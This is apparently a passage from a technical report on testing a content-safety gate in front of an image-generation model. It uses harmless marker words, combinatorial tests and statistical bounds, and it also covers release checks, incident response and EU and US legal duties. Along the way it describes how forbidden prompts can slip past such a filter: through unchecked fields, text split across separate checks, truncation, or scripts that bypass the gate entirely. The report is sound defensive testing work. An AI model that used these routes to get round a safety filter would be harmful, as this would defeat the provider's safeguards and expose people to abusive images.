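The pattern of results can identify the fault:

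| What the gate judges | Single tests blocked | Pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The whole assembled prompt | 12 of 12 | 66 of 66 |
| Everything except the place | 11 of 12 | 55 of 66 |
| The caption only | 1 of 12 | 0 of 66 |
| Every field, one at a time | 12 of 12 | 0 of 66 |
| Two groups of six fields, separately | 12 of 12 | 30 of 66 |

In the second row, one missing connection causes 12 failures. Every failed order has part of the marker in the place box, but developers who looked at each failure separately might miss this and start 12 investigations.

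The colour of the month fills in the colour field only when a customer leaves it blank, so it isn't counted among the twelve fields. It reaches the prompt through different code, though, so the developers should test it as well. That takes 12 more tests, one with the whole marker in the colour of the month and 11 with the marker split between it and each of the other fields.

### When to test three at a time

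Testing every group of three fields with a three-word marker would take 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 tests. These tests will add little to the tests of pairs if the gate judges one complete text, but they are useful if it judges overlapping groups of fields. Suppose it checks the form with the template, the form with the earlier messages, and the template with the earlier messages. Every pair of fields appears together in some check, but no check receives all three parts. The gate could then miss a violation that depends on all three, such as a fake news photograph that a filter can recognise only from a name, a scene and a caption.

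The conditions of an order are more often worth testing in groups of three. The gate might lose the caption only when the software retries an order from the mobile app that uses a customer's template. Testers who checked each of these conditions separately would miss the fault.

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical, since ten on/off conditions already give 1,024 combinations. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) describe how to test far fewer. They found that most software failures depend on one value or on two together, with progressively fewer depending on three or more. In one NASA application, single values triggered 67% of failures, and the total rose to 93% when pairs were included and 98% when triples were added. None of the failures they studied needed more than six values. But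 they warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

The testers need fewer orders because each order sets all ten conditions, so it tests one on-off setting of each of the 120 possible triples. Each triple has eight such settings, which makes 960 cases to cover, so the testers need at least 960 / 120 = 8 orders. Some overlap is unavoidable, and Kuhn and colleagues give a set of 13 that covers every case. If the card service ran its 78 marker tests under each of those 13 sets of conditions, it would run 1,014 tests instead of 79,872.

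The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v^t log n, where n is the number of conditions, v is the number of values each can take and t is the size of the groups. Adding conditions therefore requires few extra tests, but adding values can require many. With four values for each of ten conditions, covering every triple takes 151 tests, compared with more than 900 if the tests are chosen at random.

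This method can't reduce the 66 pairs in the same way. Suppose a tester puts "quagga" in six fields and "theremin" in the other six to test 36 pairs with one order. The gate will refuse the order even if it reads only one of those pairs together, which could hide faults in the other 35.

Kuhn and colleagues studied systems that included a browser, a server and medical devices. Their findings probably apply fairly well to a caption lost on its way to the filter, because that is an ordinary software fault. They are much less informative about a classifier's mistakes, which may depend on small differences in wording. *Leveraging Combinatorial Coverage in the Machine Learning Product Lifecycle* (Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to extend these methods to systems that use machine learning.

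### What 300 clean trials can establish

If all 78 tests pass, the developers know that those routes worked under the conditions they tested, but not what share of real orders could carry the marker past the gate. To estimate that share, they can pick 300 of last month's orders at random, put the marker in randomly chosen fields and rerun each order under its original conditions.

Suppose the gate blocks all 300. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. For a miss rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher rate. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%.

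The general rule is to divide 3 by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can conclude that the risk of death is probably below 1%, but not that the operation is harmless.

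A 1% bound may still be too high for an image service, since it would allow up to 100 of 10,000 daily orders through. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. That many trials are affordable because marker tests don't generate real pictures. However, the trials must be independent, because running the same order 300 times mostly shows that this one order still works.

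The bound applies only to orders like those in the sample. If one order in 500 is a retry, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no retries, so the developers still need to test rare conditions deliberately.

The trials also don't test inputs missing from the inventory. If nobody listed the "border" field, no trial put a marker there, and 300,000 clean trials would be no better than 300 as evidence that the gate covers it. Nor do the trials measure the classifier's accuracy, since a gate could block every quagga with a theremin and still allow every violet elephant.

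### How to read a failure

If a marker gets through and the stand-in for the image model records it, the gate's log shows what kind of repair the service needs.

| What the gate's log shows | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No marker, or only half of it | Coverage gap | Connect the missing input, or move the check later |
| Both words, but only in separate entries | Coverage gap in a combination | Check the assembled prompt |
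| Both words in one entry, marked "allowed" | Misjudgement | Correct the rule, policy or threshold |
| Both words in one entry, marked "blocked" | Software ignored the verdict | Turn off trial mode, or fix the code that acts on the verdict |

In the second row, both of the filter's results were correct if it received "quagga" and "theremin" in separate calls. This is easy to miss, because a developer who searches the log for each word will find both and may conclude that the filter made a mistake.

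Misjudgements should be rare in a marker test because the rule only compares letters. When one happens, the cause might be a hidden character inside a word or a copy of the filter that never received the rule.

Sometimes the gate allows the order, but the stand-in never receives the marker. For example, the rewriter may have replaced "quagga" with "zebra". That test is inconclusive, and the tester should repeat it with a word that the rewriter keeps.

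The marker test can miss truncation by the classifier. If the classifier drops everything after the first 300 words, for example, the text match still finds a marker in the caption at the end of the prompt, and the log may contain the full text. The developers should also submit the longest prompt the service allows and compare its length with the classifier's count of the text it processed. If the classifier doesn't report a count, they can put an obviously forbidden request at the end of a long prompt, then submit the same request alone. Different verdicts suggest that the classifier cut off the request or that the surrounding text diluted it. Either problem calls for a shorter prompt limit.

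### Keeping coverage after a release

A gate that passes every test in March can fail in April because somebody added a field. The service can catch this with an automatic check that runs before each release:

```
release_check():
    order = an ordinary order
    for each field in the software's own definition of an order:
        put a different allowed test word in the field
    send the order through the gate to the stand-in model

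    sent = test words that the stand-in received
    judged = test words in the gate's whole-prompt log entry
    if any word is in sent but not in judged: stop the release
    if any word is in neither: ask a developer to explain why
```

The test words are nonsense words that no rule forbids, because a forbidden word would stop the order before it reached the stand-in. The check takes its list of fields from the software's definition of an order, not from a list kept by hand. When a developer adds a "border" field, the next run puts a test word in it, and the release stops if that word reaches the model but not the gate.

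This check will miss text that isn't part of an order, such as a designer's change to a preset or a new default value in the database. The service can catch some of these changes on live orders by using the gate's stored fingerprints to compare sent inputs with approved ones. Any sent input without a matching approval should raise an alarm.

But that comparison covers only requests that pass through software with fingerprinting. A forgotten script with its own key to the image model would leave no record on either side. The supplier's bill provides an independent count. If the supplier charged for 10,412 pictures in a day and the gate approved requests for 10,380, the developers should find out where the other 32 came from. The gate may have counted a set of pictures as one, which would be harmless, or a program may be bypassing the gate.

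The service should run the 78 marker tests separately for the website, the mobile app and any programming interface it offers to other businesses, for a total of 234 tests. It should also test old versions of the mobile app for as long as customers can use them, since they may send fields in a different format. The programming interface may accept fields that neither the website nor the app shows.

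The developers should test retries by making the stand-in fail the first time and having the software change the colour of the month before trying again. To test stored templates, they can publish a clean one, add the marker to its text afterwards and confirm that the gate blocks the next order. Running all these tests nightly is sensible because a supplier can change its software on a day when the card service releases nothing.

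### After the developers find a gap

The first step is to close the route, even if a proper repair will take longer. If the border field bypasses the gate, the developers can remove it from the form and make the server refuse any order that still includes it. The server needs to do this because the mobile app may still send the field after it is hidden on the website. The developers should also pause the automatic deletion of records for the affected orders, because they will need those records to find out what got through.

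Next, they check what the gap let through. Suppose the border field was live for 40 days and 200 orders a day used it, or 8,000 in total. If one in 1,000 asked for a purple elephant, there are eight forbidden cards. The gate from the start of this report, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would find about six of them and wrongly flag about 400 innocent cards. A person could review the flagged cards in a day or two, but wouldn't see the two forbidden cards that the gate missed. For a serious kind of harm, the service should probably review all 8,000 or use a slower, more accurate model.

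If the service has already deleted the prompts, it may have to rely on finished cards in customers' accounts. It should also check every template that used the border field and withdraw the bad versions.

The developers then add the failed order to their permanent tests, with the marker in place of the forbidden content. They should confirm that the new test fails on the old software and passes on the repaired version, because a test that passes on both doesn't detect this gap. It also makes sense to check other fields that the same team added in the same way, because the team may have repeated the mistake.

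### Legal duties

Legal reporting duties apply to content such as intimate images made without consent and sexual images of children, not to harmless content such as a purple elephant. These duties differ between countries.

An EU ban on AI systems that produce either kind took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the ban covers providers of general image tools as well as apps intended for this purpose. It applies to a general tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and if the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse.

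A coverage gap could meet both conditions. If a shared template uses hidden wording to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, and the gate never checks that wording, the outcome is easy to reproduce. The provider's position would be worse if it left the template in place after a complaint, because the duty includes correcting reported misuse.

The regulation's introduction lists prompt guardrails, content filters and output controls among the possible safeguards. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Dated results from marker tests could help a provider show this, but the provider would also need evidence that its classifier works. Guidelines from the Commission may clarify the standard. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's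 *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

For intimate images of adults, the ban doesn't cover an edit that leaves the exposure and sexual activity unchanged, such as a new background or an added heading. This exception doesn't apply to child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

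The new EU provisions set no deadline for reporting a gap to an authority. The law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes a separate duty under the AI Act for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A greeting-card generator is unlikely to be high-risk, but a company whose image tool is part of a medical product, for instance, should check whether the duty applies.

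The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline. They must do so as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of the facts. Reviewing a gap in the gate's coverage can produce that knowledge, so the service should decide beforehand who will file the report and how staff will handle the material. It also needs legal advice on whether it counts as a "provider" under this law.

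Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, report that new rules in the US and the UK require intimate deepfakes of adults to be removed within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed period. A service that hosts shared templates or public galleries should find out which of its pages these rules cover and when the 48 hours begin. It also needs someone on duty at weekends, since a complaint that arrives on Friday evening could otherwise go unread for more than 60 hours.
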